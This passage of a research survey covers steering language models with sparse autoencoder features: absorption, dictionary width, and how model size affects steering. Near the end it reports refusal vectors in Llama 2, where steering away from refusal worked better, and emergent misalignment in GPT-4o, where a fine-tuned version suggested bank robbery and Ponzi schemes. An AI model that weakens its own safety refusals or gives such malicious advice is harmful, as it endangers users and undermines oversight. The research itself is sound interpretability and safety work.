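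When the input is p + u, the parent's feature has activation 1 − δ and the child's has activation 1. The reconstruction is

(1 − δ)·p + (u + δp) = p + u

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, but the two activations add up to 2 − δ. An SAE trained with a penalty on this sum can therefore reduce it from 2 to 1 by absorbing the parent completely (δ = 1), without increasing the reconstruction error.

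The sparsity penalty in the proof includes only the activations. The loss that Templeton and colleagues used multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder direction, and absorption lengthens the child's direction. The penalty then becomes (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 to about 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1. Absorption still lowers the penalty, but by less than in the proof.

In other toy experiments, the parent's feature was sometimes weakened rather than silenced. When the child occurred with the parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%, the parent's feature activated at 0.67 on inputs with both, down from 1. Absorption also occurred in an SAE that limits the number of active features directly, without penalising their size.

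### How often it happens

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and their own SAEs on Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs, which have widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 on the same model, the absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the linear classifier gets right. It is probably an underestimate because it counts a token only if the general features are completely inactive and a single other feature clearly dominates the model's answer. It therefore misses partial absorption and absorption by several features together. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because the model has already copied the letter to the position of the answer by then.

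Sparsity also affected the kinds of errors letter features made. In very sparse SAEs, these features were rarely wrong when active but missed many words, while in dense SAEs they caught most words but had many false positives. A low L0 therefore makes features more specific but less sensitive. Someone who checks a feature only by reading the texts that activate it will see that it is specific, but not that it misses many words.

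### One parent and three children

The effect of splitting on the size of a push is easiest to see in a small invented example. Suppose p is a direction for San Francisco, and a wider dictionary has features for its food, its bridges and its neighbourhoods. Each child direction is an equal mixture of p and its own detail, which is what full absorption produces in the proof above:

cᵢ = (p + uᵢ)/√2

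The three details are perpendicular to p and to one another. Each child is then at 45 degrees to the parent and at 60 degrees to the other children. The table shows how far a steering vector of length 10 moves the residual stream along each direction.

| Steering vector, length 10 | Along the parent | Along the food child | Along each other child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 10 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Food child | 7.1 | 10 | 5 |
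| Sum of the three children, rescaled | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

Steering on the food child pushes the model more strongly towards the city's food than steering on the parent does, but 29% less strongly towards San Francisco in general. Raising the strength to 14.1 would make up for that loss, but it would also add 10 units of food, and the larger total may make the output less fluent. In this example, splitting allows narrower steering towards the city's food but weakens steering towards the city as a whole.

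Adding up the children recovers most of the parent's direction. With n children in this arrangement, the sum has a cosine similarity of √(n/(n+1)) with the parent, which is 0.87 for three children and 0.96 for eleven. The sum needs rescaling, because adding 10 units of each of three children would move the vector by 24.5 units. To move it by 10, each child needs a strength of only about 4.1.

These results depend on the angle, which may be larger than 45 degrees. The cosine of 0.12 between "short" and "starts with S" corresponds to 83 degrees. At that angle, steering with one child at a strength of 10 would add only 1.2 units of the parent. If the children's details were again perpendicular to one another, the sum of eleven children would have 37% of its length along the parent, and reaching 77% would take about a hundred children. In practice, one would steer with the general feature, which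 still exists after absorption and still points in the right direction.

The example also leaves out the later layers. A model might respond to the food direction by writing about restaurants anywhere, or might ignore it. We can therefore work out from the geometry how the push is divided, but not what the model will write.

### Turning a concept up or down

Steering with one child feature may be enough to amplify a concept. Each of the three directions partly represents San Francisco, so a strong enough push along any one of them should make the model write about the city, though the text may focus too much on one aspect, such as its food.

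Missing a feature matters more when the goal is to suppress a concept. Suppose the text is about the city's food, and the residual vector holds 10 units of p and 10 of the food detail. In a dictionary with the three children but no parent, an ideal SAE would represent this with the food feature alone, at an activation of 14.1. Clamping the bridge and neighbourhood features to zero would do nothing, because both are already inactive. An experimenter who found only those two features would suppress the city fully in some texts and not at all in others.

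Clamping the food feature to zero removes the city, but also the food detail. A narrower dictionary with an intact parent feature would have worked better, since clamping the parent removes 10 units of San Francisco and leaves the food in place. Subtracting a fixed amount of the parent's direction works even when the parent feature is silent, but it affects every token.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for comparing SAEs. They say that when a concept is spread over many features, steering a few important ones can be enough to change a model's behaviour, but removing the concept by setting features to zero requires finding them all. This fits Goodfire's experience with near-duplicate features in Llama.

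A group of features should help amplification only if its members differ. If several directions are nearly the same, their rescaled sum points in nearly the same direction as each of them, as may have happened with the eight Eiffel Tower features in Llama.

### An editing test at two widths

Chanin and colleagues also tried to change Gemma-2-2B's answers, which is closer to steering than their other experiments. For each word, they set the feature for its first letter to zero and set the feature for a randomly chosen letter to its average activation on words that begin with that letter. They then checked whether the model's answer changed from the word's first letter to the randomly chosen one.

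Across layers 0 to 9, features from the 16,000-feature SAEs edited the answer better than those from the 65,000-feature SAEs. The best results came from layers 7 to 9 and from SAEs with an L0 between 75 and 150, a fairly dense range. The comparison appears only in charts. Because the model was the same throughout, this is direct evidence that a wider dictionary can make individual features less effective.

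The averages hide the fact that the edit changed the answer completely for some words and had no effect on others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because the edit can't remove letter information that another feature encodes, but the team did not check whether the unaffected words were the ones with absorption.

The test is a limited guide to steering. It combines suppression with amplification, so a poor result could come from either. It also uses natural activation strengths, well below those in most steering experiments, and only one feature per letter. If the wider SAE had split a letter between two features, using both might have closed some of the gap.

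### New features and recombined ones

The San Francisco example suggests that features form a tree, with each feature in a narrow dictionary dividing into more specific ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found less orderly relationships between features. They tested whether a wide enough SAE would find a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further.

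Stitching is a way to compare dictionaries by moving features from a wider SAE into a narrower one trained on the same layer. If adding a feature reduces the reconstruction error, the feature must supply something the narrow SAE lacked. If the error rises, the narrow SAE already represented the same information, and the reconstruction now contains it twice.

Testing every combination would have been impossible, so Leask and colleagues sorted the features by geometry. A feature counted as new if its decoder direction had a cosine below 0.7 with every direction in the narrower SAE. (For Gemma-2-2B, the threshold was 0.4.) The procedure then ran in two stages:

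1. Add the new features one by one. The error falls and L0 rises.
2. Take each group of similar features, remove the narrow SAE's members and insert the wide SAE's. On average the error falls again, and so does L0.

On GPT-2-small, they did this for four doublings, from 768 features to 12,288. In the first doubling, 657 of the 1,536 features in the wider SAE were new, and adding them cut the narrow SAE's error by almost 10%. One was a feature for the phrase "make sure", which had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the closest features in the narrow SAE. Such features only help steering, because they add directions that the narrow dictionary did not have.

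More surprisingly, some of the similar features each closely resembled two or more features in the narrow SAE, so they looked like combinations rather than subdivisions. In Leask and colleagues' example, a narrow SAE might have three features for colours and three for shapes, and use two of them to represent a blue square. An SAE with nine features can have one for each combination, so it needs only one to represent the blue square. This makes the code sparser, but the larger SAE no longer has separate features for "blue" and "square".

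This makes it harder to control colour and shape separately. Steering towards blue now means adding three child features, as in the San Francisco example, here blue circle, blue square and blue triangle. Suppressing blue means clamping all three to zero, which also erases the shapes of blue objects.

To look for such combinations in a real dictionary, the team trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a wide SAE for GPT-2-small. The second SAE had 2,304 units and used about four of them to describe each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into units for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The units closely resembled the features of an SAE of similar width trained on the model itself. When given descriptions of a feature's units, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature from five options 73%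 of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

These decompositions are partial, since the second SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. The rest may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous scientists with a connection to Germany. Still, adding the Einstein direction also adds some of the directions for Germany and for words beginning with E, which isn't clear from the label.

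Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width is right for every purpose and advise trying several. They include steering among these purposes but did not test it.

### What SAEBench measured

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types, each with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features. Most of their analysis is on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, so the number of features changes while the model stays the same.

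Four of their tests intervene on features:

| Test | Intervention | What the researchers read |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation removal | Set a few features to zero | A classifier's accuracy on the intended task |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Set one class's features to zero | The accuracy of classifiers for that class and for others |
| RAVEL | Swap feature values between two words | The model's completions |
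| Unlearning | Clamp features to negative values where they are active | The model's answers to exam questions |

The first test starts with a classifier that is meant to recognise a person's profession but has also learned to rely on gender. If a small set of features contains everything about gender and nothing else, setting them to zero should make the classifier better at recognising professions.

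For most types of SAE, the score on this test fell as the dictionary grew. The decline persisted when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of features removed between 5 and 500, so the standard test's fixed number of 20, which is a smaller share of a larger dictionary, doesn't seem to be the only cause. They suspect that feature splitting and absorption contribute to the decline. Absorption also got worse with width in every type of SAE, though only slightly in one.

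Leask and colleagues ran the second test on GPT-2-small, using SAEs whose L0 stayed between about 35 and 44 while width rose from 768 to 98,304. Scores also generally fell as width increased, but not at every step.

As dictionaries got wider, their features became easier to label, and a language model could predict more accurately which texts would activate them. Reconstruction also improved. A wider dictionary therefore tends to have clearer individual features, but a fixed number of them captures less of a broad concept.

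Some of the decline may come from undertraining, because Karvonen and colleagues trained every SAE on the same amount of text, and wider SAEs need more.

The first two tests remove features from the SAE's output and run a classifier on the result. The language model generates no text, so this isn't steering in the usual sense. Because the tests only remove concepts, they bear on suppression and don't show whether a feature from a wide dictionary can still introduce its concept into a text.

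RAVEL comes closer. For example, it tests whether an edit can make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. But the method learns which features to swap and can choose as many as it needs, so a good score doesn't mean that any single feature can change one fact without changing others. The unlearning test could use only one of the existing exams because Gemma-2-2B did too poorly on the rest. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* did compare steering with features from autoencoders of 32,000 and 128,000 features on Llama-3.1-8B, but the results were mixed, and it measured side effects, not success.

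### Keeping the general features

Only one type of SAE generally improved with width on the first test, and it was designed to prevent splitting and absorption. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train several nested dictionaries, each containing all the features of the smaller ones. Their main SAE has 65,536 features, and its loss adds up the errors of five reconstructions. The smallest uses only the first 2,048 features, the next uses the first 6,144, and so on up to the full set.

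This discourages absorption. Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 features and "short" comes later. The smallest reconstruction can't use the "short" feature, so if the general feature were inactive on that word, the reconstruction would lack the information about its first letter and the error would rise. Training therefore favors keeping the general feature active. Two features in the same group could presumably still absorb one another.

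Bussmann and colleagues compared this SAE with a BatchTopK SAE that has the same number of features and the same sparsity (an L0 of 40) but no nesting. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK in which the number of active features can differ between tokens.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features per first letter | 3 | 1 |

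The loss in reconstruction quality was small compared with the drop in absorption. The decoder directions also overlapped less, and the features were about as easy to label. Training with five nested dictionaries took about 50% longer.

In a smaller experiment on a model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 features had one for female words, active on "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature did not activate on "Lily" and "Sue", which had features of their own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had separate features for both names and a general feature that still activated on them. A user could therefore choose to steer with the general feature or a name-specific one, instead of being limited to the level of detail set by the dictionary's width.

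Karvonen and colleagues found, however, that Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than others at an L0 above 200 and showed no advantage in removing spurious correlations in Pythia-160M. They suspect that such a small model represents concepts like professions too weakly for the test to work. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful features in every training run or at every level of sparsity. A feature tested for steering may therefore have no exact equivalent after retraining.

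Bussmann and colleagues say that wide SAEs become less reliable for steering, among other uses, but their main experiments remove features and check classifier outputs rather than steer generated text. If absorption is the main problem, nesting should help suppression most, because the general feature would be active wherever its concept occurs. It should help amplification less, because an absorbed feature still has a usable decoder direction. Amplification would benefit more for broad concepts that an ordinary wide dictionary has split up completely.

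## Do larger models respond differently to feature steering?

Feature splitting depends on the width of the dictionary. Model size could affect steering in other ways, even if the features were equally good. A larger model has more layers to process an added vector, and it may be better at returning to the user's question after a strange start. Only a few studies have steered models of several sizes by the same procedure, and their results differ on whether steering gets harder or easier as models grow.

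### Restarting in the middle of an answer

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while steering it with a feature for body positions. The model began to explain standing, sitting and lying. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible account of probability, even though the team was still adding the feature's direction at every token. The new explanation included a stray reference to Snell's law, a law of optics.

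The team calls this endogenous steering resistance, because the recovery comes from the model rather than from a new instruction. To find out how common it is, they tested instruction-trained versions of Gemma-2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B:

1. Take one of 38 everyday requests, such as how to fold a fitted sheet or solve a quadratic equation.
2. Pick a random feature that has nothing to do with it. The team excluded the 100 features most active in the model's normal answer. Where labels were available, they also excluded features with abstract labels.
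3. Add the feature's decoder direction at every token the model generates, at a strength calibrated for that feature.
4. Have Claude 4.5 Haiku divide the answer into attempts and score each one from 0 to 100. A new attempt counts only if the model explicitly says that it is starting again.

The calibrated strength is the one at which first attempts average 30 out of 100. Without steering, the models averaged 88 to 92. Most steered answers were either largely on topic or completely derailed, so the average of 30 reflects a mixture of the two. Because the calibration makes steering about equally disruptive in every model, the comparison can't show whether larger models need stronger steering to go off topic.

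Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers. In about half of these, the last attempt scored higher than the first, so the model explicitly recovered in 3.8% of all answers. The other four models, with over 4,500 answers each, restarted in at most 1.2% of answers and recovered in less than 1%. Gemma-2-2B restarted only five times. Steering causes the restarts, since the team found none in 7,892 answers without it. When four other language models regraded a sample of the answers, all of them also put Llama-3.3-70B first.

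These restarts are a small obstacle to steering. More than 96% of the largest model's answers contained no successful restart, and even successful restarts often kept some of the unwanted topic.

Recovery also occurred only in a narrow range of strengths. When McKenzie and colleagues tried ten strengths on Llama-3.3-70B, applying the same strength to every feature, recoveries peaked at 1.0% of answers, at a strength slightly below the calibrated average. At higher strengths, the text became too repetitive for the model to correct itself. The peak was lower than the 3.8% found when strength was calibrated for each feature, because a single strength is too much for some features and too little for others.

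Telling Llama-3.3-70B in the prompt to stop and get back on track if it went off topic had a larger effect than any of this. With that instruction, it restarted in 31.7% of answers and recovered in 14.8%. The same instruction had less effect on the smaller models. Larger models might be better at detecting a problem, but they may simply follow such instructions more readily.

### Correcting the text or resisting the vector

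A model could recover from steering because the off-topic text in its own answer prompts a correction, regardless of what caused that text. Alternatively, something inside the model might counteract the added vector itself.

To separate the two, the team took off-topic openings of 500 to 2,000 characters from Llama-3.3-70B's steered answers and had the same model, now unsteered, continue each one as its own answer. The model restarted in 7.0 to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the opening, and about 95% of these restarts improved the answer. With steering on throughout and no supplied opening, it restarted in 2 to 3% of answers to the same requests, and about half of those restarts improved the answer.

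Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering makes the correction less likely to succeed. (The steered rate is somewhat too low, because requiring a long off-topic opening excludes requests on which the model had corrected itself early.)

Given this result, the gap between the larger and smaller models could reflect a difference in how they continue a bad answer rather than in how they respond to steering. The smaller models may rarely restart after any off-topic opening, steered or not. Giving the same openings to an unsteered Llama-3.1-8B would test this, but the team ran the experiment only on the 70-billion-parameter model.

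A further experiment measured how well the model stays on topic after the restart, while steering continues. It used 447 recoveries from Llama-3.3-70B and a simpler judge that rated only relevance. These scores can't be compared with the earlier ones.

| Text rated, all written under steering | Average score |
|---|---|
| Answer with no supplied opening | 8.7 |
| Continuation of an on-topic opening | 30.4 |
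| Text after the model's own restart | 54.5 |

The unsteered model wrote the on-topic openings, which were as long as the text after the restart. If the steered model stayed on topic only because it had recent on-topic text to continue, these openings should have helped as much as the restart did, but they provided roughly half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest several explanations for the rest. A passage that calls the earlier text a mistake may be a stronger cue than an ordinary on-topic passage, or the restart may trigger an internal process that opposes the steering vector.

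The difference may also be a selection effect. The study counts an answer as a recovery only if its last attempt beat its first, so the third row averages only successes, while the second row averages whatever followed the opening. About half of the model's restarts fail, and including them would lower the third figure, though nobody has reported by how much.

### Clamping 26 features to zero

The team also looked for features that contribute to the restarts. They paired each of the 38 requests with its proper answer and with an answer to another request, and found 26 candidate features whose activity differed between the two. Clamping all 26 to zero during steering lowered the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5% and the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while the first attempts stayed about as bad as before. Clamping random features with similar activity did not lower either rate.

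These 26 features therefore seem to have some causal role, but nearly three quarters of the recoveries occurred without them. Their labels range from hesitation and uncertainty, which seems plausible, to the acknowledgements sections of academic papers. Eight of the 26 were more active on matching answers than on mismatched ones, the opposite of what a detector of off-topic text should do.

Because the team had found the features using the same 38 requests, they repeated the test on 20 new ones.

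| Features clamped to zero | Answers | Recovery rate | Recoveries implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 239 | 5.0% | 12 |
| The 18 more active on mismatched answers | 239 | 3.3% | 8 |
| The 8 more active on matching answers | 240 | 2.9% | 7 |
| All 26 | 238 | 3.8% | 9 |

The paper describes these as reductions of 30 to 45%, but clamping all 26 features gives a reduction of only 24%. More importantly, the comparison depends on a difference of three to five answers. It is consistent with the main result but adds little to it.

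### Vectors from Wikipedia titles

Resistance also occurs with directions that do not come from an SAE. To get directions for arbitrary topics, the team ran random Wikipedia article titles through Llama-3.3-70B, recorded the residual vectors at the steered layer and subtracted their average from each. Steering with 62 of these directions led to explicit recovery in ten of 278 answers (3.6%, 95% confidence interval 2.0 to 6.5%), which is consistent with the 3.8% for SAE features.

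The Wikipedia vectors also suggest that a mismatch between layers doesn't explain the model's recovery. The SAE for Llama-3.3-70B learned its directions at layer 50, but the team added them at layer 33, where the model may use somewhat different directions for the same concepts. The Wikipedia vectors came from layer 33, and the model recovered from them about as often as from the SAE directions.

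If any off-topic direction has the same effect, the effect reflects steering in general and is not evidence that SAE features in particular become harder to use as models grow.

### What else differs between the five models

The largest model differs from the others in several respects besides size, and McKenzie and colleagues say that they can't separate the effects of size, architecture and training. Its resistance therefore can't be attributed to the increase from 27 to 70 billion parameters alone.

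| Model | Layer steered | Layers left, approximately | Explicit recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 16 of 26 | 10 | Below 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19 of 32 | 13 | Below 1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 of 42 | 16 | Below 1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 22 of 46 | 24 | Below 1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33 of 80 | 47 | 3.8% |

The number of layers after the steered one is probably the most serious confound. Llama-3.3-70B had about 47 layers left to process the added vector, nearly twice as many as any other model in the study. The team chose layer 33 because steering there gave clearer recoveries than at layer 50, and they suspect this is because steering earlier leaves more computation to correct the effect. If so, the extra layers could also explain part of the gap between the models. Duan's comparison of side effects in four models has the same weakness. Steering Llama-3.1-8B at 40% of its depth and Llama-3.3-70B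 at 60% would help separate the effect of steering depth from that of model size.

The team also chose the layer for Gemma-2-27B after seeing results from layers 22 and 34, keeping layer 22, which showed more recovery. This choice favours Gemma-2-27B, which still recovered in fewer than 1% of answers, so it isn't a reason to doubt the gap.

The SAEs also differ. The team steered the instruction-trained Gemma models using SAEs trained on the base versions. The dictionaries had about 16,000 features for the two smaller Gemma models and 131,000 for the largest. Width could matter because a wider dictionary has more specific features, which might produce text that is easier to recognise as off topic.

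Training may matter as much as model size. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B was trained on invented answers that went off topic and then corrected themselves. As the share of these examples grew, the model restarted its answers more often under steering, though the restarts succeeded no more often than before. The restart rate can therefore change a great deal while model size stays the same. Llama-3.3-70B is also a later release than Llama-3.1-8B, and differences in their instruction training could have affected how readily each writes "wait".

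Finally, the judge counts only announced restarts. A model can also recover by drifting back to the question without comment, and a smaller model might do this fairly often. The team tried to measure silent recovery with a more general judge, but a person's ratings of 40 of the same answers showed that the judge was unreliable. The person gave an average of 3.3 to answers the judge had scored at least 8 out of 10 for recovery. The team therefore left the measure out of its results, and the rate of silent recovery at each size is unknown.

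Even if larger models do resist steering more, it is unclear whether they would resist useful steering. The experiment deliberately steered models towards concrete, irrelevant subjects. The team excluded abstract features, such as one for politely declining a request, because models seem to have trouble recognising their effects as abnormal. People who steer for safety or tone mostly want abstract features like these.

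### Refusal vectors in Llama 2

An earlier study, *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2025), avoided some of these problems by using a single family of models, the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It used dense steering vectors, so its results don't depend on dictionary width.

They built each vector from pairs of answers to harmful requests, one refusing and one complying. At every layer, they subtracted the activation for the compliant answer from the activation for the refusal and averaged the differences. They then added the vector at one layer at a time and measured how much it changed the model's choice between a refusal and a compliant answer. The largest change over all layers became smaller as the models grew, and the team summarised the trend with a curve:

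y = 0.081 + 2.4·e^(−0.42x)

Here y is the largest change and x is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives about 0.21 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.09 for the 13-billion one and 0.08 for the 70-billion one, so nearly all of the decline happens between the two smaller models. The curve has three adjustable constants and the team fitted it to three models, so the good fit is no evidence that the relationship is exponential or that the curve would hold for a model with a trillion parameters.

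Ali and colleagues suggest that steering has a smaller effect in larger models because more computation after the steered layer weakens the vector's influence. McKenzie and colleagues cite the result as consistent with theirs. The smaller effect might also come from weaker steering. Ali and colleagues kept each vector at the average length of the differences it came from, and did not scale it to the length of the model's residual vectors. If the differences are shorter relative to the residual vectors in larger models, the same procedure steers those models less strongly. Their paper lists testing stronger vectors as a follow-up experiment.

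The larger models may also have had less room for refusal to increase. In all three models, steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it. The team attributes this to safety training having already pushed the models close to the maximum refusal rate. If the larger models were closer to that maximum, refusal vectors would have less effect on them even if all the models processed the vectors in the same way.

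The paper says only that steering with SAE features will probably scale similarly, since both methods change the residual stream. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment doesn't test it. Refusal is also only one behaviour, and companies deliberately train it into their chat models.

### Switching tools in Gemma 3

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind AxBench, found the opposite trend in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*. A tool is an outside function that a language model can use by writing its name, for example to look up the weather or send an email. The researchers tried to make models name a different tool from the one the user needed.

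They also used dense vectors. For each of 15 tools, they averaged the residual vectors at the last token of two example requests. To switch from one tool to another, they subtracted the first tool's average from the second's, multiplied the result by 0.7 and added it at the last token of a new request. They did this at the model's last layer. A trial succeeded if the model then wrote the full name of the intended tool.

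Fifteen tools form 210 ordered pairs. In the instruction-trained Gemma 3 models, the success rate rose from 7% at 270 million parameters to 78% at 27 billion. In the Qwen 3 family, it rose from 45% at 0.6 billion to 78% at 14 billion. Without steering, the models with at least 4 billion parameters wrote the intended name in at most 1% of cases.

The two trends can both be correct, because Wu, Wang and colleagues steered at the last layer. Only the step that turns the vector into a prediction comes after it, so a larger model has no extra layers after that point that could weaken the change. They also set the strength as a fraction of the distance between the two tools in the model's activations, which adjusts for differences in scale between models. Larger models also write tool calls more reliably, so they may be better at completing the call once steering has changed its first word.

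Results level off at 78% because of how the test is set up. Four of the tools have names that begin with "get", and steering at the last layer changes only the first token the model writes, so it can't turn one of these names into another. In practice this limits a model to about 165 of the 210 pairs, and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model reached 163.

Results varied less consistently with model size on tools taken from other benchmarks. On airline tools, the success rate was 60% at 1 billion parameters, 57% and 70% at the next two sizes, and 47% at 27 billion. Each model was tested on only 30 pairs, so some of the variation is probably chance. Even so, the steady rise was measured on a single invented list of tools, and changing which example request was held out for testing changed the success rate by as much as 19 points.

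### Counting features for tools

The same study used SAEs to look for features associated with individual tools. Each SAE had about 16,000 features, while model size varied a hundredfold. A feature counted as tool-specific if its activation exceeded 0.1 for exactly one of the 15 tools. The table compares the number of tool-specific features in the instruction-trained models with the success of the dense vectors. Depths are approximate.

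| Gemma 3 model | Calls switched | Specific features at 50% depth | At 65% depth | At 85% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 7% | 9 | 9 | 16 |
| 1B | 31% | 36 | 125 | 81 |
| 4B | 56% | 50 | 36 | 80 |
| 12B | 73% | 31 | 56 | 78 |
| 27B | 78% | 45 | 60 | 75 |

The smallest model has few tool-specific features and is hard to steer, but otherwise the number of these features is a poor predictor of steering success. At 85% depth, the number falls slightly from 1 to 27 billion parameters, while the success of steering more than doubles. The base version of the smallest model has 77 tool-specific features at that depth and the instruction-trained version has 16, yet steering switched 14 of the 210 pairs in each version.

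This is only weak evidence that features don't become more specific as models grow. Wu, Wang and colleagues warn that counts from different SAEs are not directly comparable, and every model here has its own SAE. A fixed threshold of 0.1 may be strict in one model and lax in another, depending on how large activations usually are. A feature unrelated to tool choice could also pass the test because only one of the tools deals with weather.

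This result is a good reason not to infer that a model can be steered on a task from the number of features that seem to match it. But the team did not steer with any of these features, so the result doesn't show that SAE features control larger models badly.

### Features that depend on context

The remaining evidence on specificity across model sizes is indirect. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested whether the features active on a noun stay active when an adjective comes before it. In "yellow shovel", for example, one might expect the features for "shovel" to stay active and some for "yellow" to join them, because a yellow shovel is still a shovel.

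They built 200 series of phrases, each adding up to five adjectives to a noun, and compared the features active on the noun itself. Typically, between 20 and 60% of the original features became inactive, and the share grew with the number of adjectives. Their main figures come from the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 model, but they report broadly similar trends in models of up to 27 billion parameters, so greater size apparently doesn't remove the problem.

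The feature mainly lacks sensitivity, not specificity, since a shovel is still present whenever it is active. The features that disappeared also had slightly less accurate automatic labels than those that stayed, so clearly labelled features may be less affected. Absorption may be a cause, but Bolik and colleagues found similar trends in Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to prevent it.

The lost features would cause the same trouble for steering as absorbed ones, mainly that clamping them to zero does nothing. If features are lost as often in large models as in small ones, suppressing a concept through a single feature should be about equally unreliable in both. However, in their main experiments, Bolik and colleagues studied which features are active, not the effects of steering with them.

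A forum post informally compares features in GPT-2 and Gemma-2-9B. It provides little evidence about how size affects specificity, because the two models also differ in family, training data and SAEs.

### What a matched comparison needs

For a long time, the available SAEs made it hard to run better-controlled comparisons between model sizes. Google's *Gemma Scope* has SAEs for only three layers of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, all with a width of about 131,000 features. Anyone comparing that model with the smaller ones, as McKenzie and colleagues did, had to accept the resulting differences in depth and width.

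Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, released in December 2025, removes much of this obstacle. It is a collection of SAEs and related tools that covers every layer of every Gemma 3 model. The models have 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters, and all the SAEs are JumpReLU SAEs (McDougall, Conmy et al., *Gemma Scope 2* technical paper, 2025). The collection includes tools for the chat versions, so researchers no longer have to steer a chat model with features from its base version. The SAEs also use a form of Matryoshka training.

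For the 4-billion-parameter chat model, Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* lists SAEs in four widths, from about 16,000 to 1 million features, and three target L0 ranges (10 to 20, 30 to 60, and 60 to 150). *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests a width of 262,000 and an L0 between 30 and 60 for most people looking for features to steer with, but adds that narrower SAEs may also be useful.

With such a collection, an experimenter can vary model size and dictionary width separately. They could steer all five models with 16,000-feature SAEs of similar L0, then steer one model with SAEs of different widths. The first comparison alone would probably be unfair to the larger models, since Gao and colleagues found that a larger model needs more features to reach the same reconstruction error. Repeating it at several widths would show whether a larger model that responds poorly to steering with a narrow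 dictionary does better with a wide one.

Wang and colleagues' test on Gemma 2 is the closest so far to the first comparison. It kept the width fixed and found no clear improvement with size. But neither that test nor AxBench used models above 9 billion parameters, whereas the apparent resistance in Llama occurred in a model with 70 billion.

Differences in depth would complicate even a well-matched experiment. The smallest Gemma 3 model has 18 layers and the largest has 62. Steering both halfway through leaves about 9 layers in one and 31 in the other, while leaving 9 layers in both means steering the larger one near its end. No choice of layers matches both relative depth and the number of layers remaining, so the experiment would have to test steering at several layers in each model. This would show whether a larger model resists steering only when many layers remain.

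Steering strength also needs careful comparison across model sizes. McKenzie and colleagues calibrated each feature to cause the same loss of quality, which allows a fair comparison of what happens afterwards. But this hides the strength required, which may itself change with model size. Reporting the calibrated strength as a fraction of the residual vector's length would preserve that information.

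Luo and colleagues (2026) compared Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and found that the apparent advantage of sparse features over dense vectors depended on how the researchers matched the dense baseline.

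## What has feature steering been used for in the largest models?

Researchers have used SAE features to steer GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and several versions of Claude. (OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their models' sizes, so we are assuming that GPT-4o and Claude have more than 70 billion parameters.) Each study steers a single model and doesn't compare dictionary widths, so none can show how model size or dictionary width affects steering. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly used steering to test explanations of a model's behaviour, which requires much less of a feature than controlling a product does.

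### Bad advice in GPT-4o

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o, or training it further, on a relatively small set of insecure code examples made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They could read and edit GPT-4o's activations because they work at OpenAI.

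The team got the same effect with wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, one version of the model trained only on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

The team suspected that fine-tuning had strengthened some broader concept already present in GPT-4o. To find it, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer, using part of the model's original training data, and compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

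1. Give 44 test prompts to both versions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and compute each feature's average activation.
2. Rank the features by how much their activation rose after fine-tuning, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of these at one fixed strength. For the features that cause the most misalignment, adjust the strength so that at most 10% of answers are incoherent.
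4. Keep the ten strongest, and only then label them from the texts that activate them.

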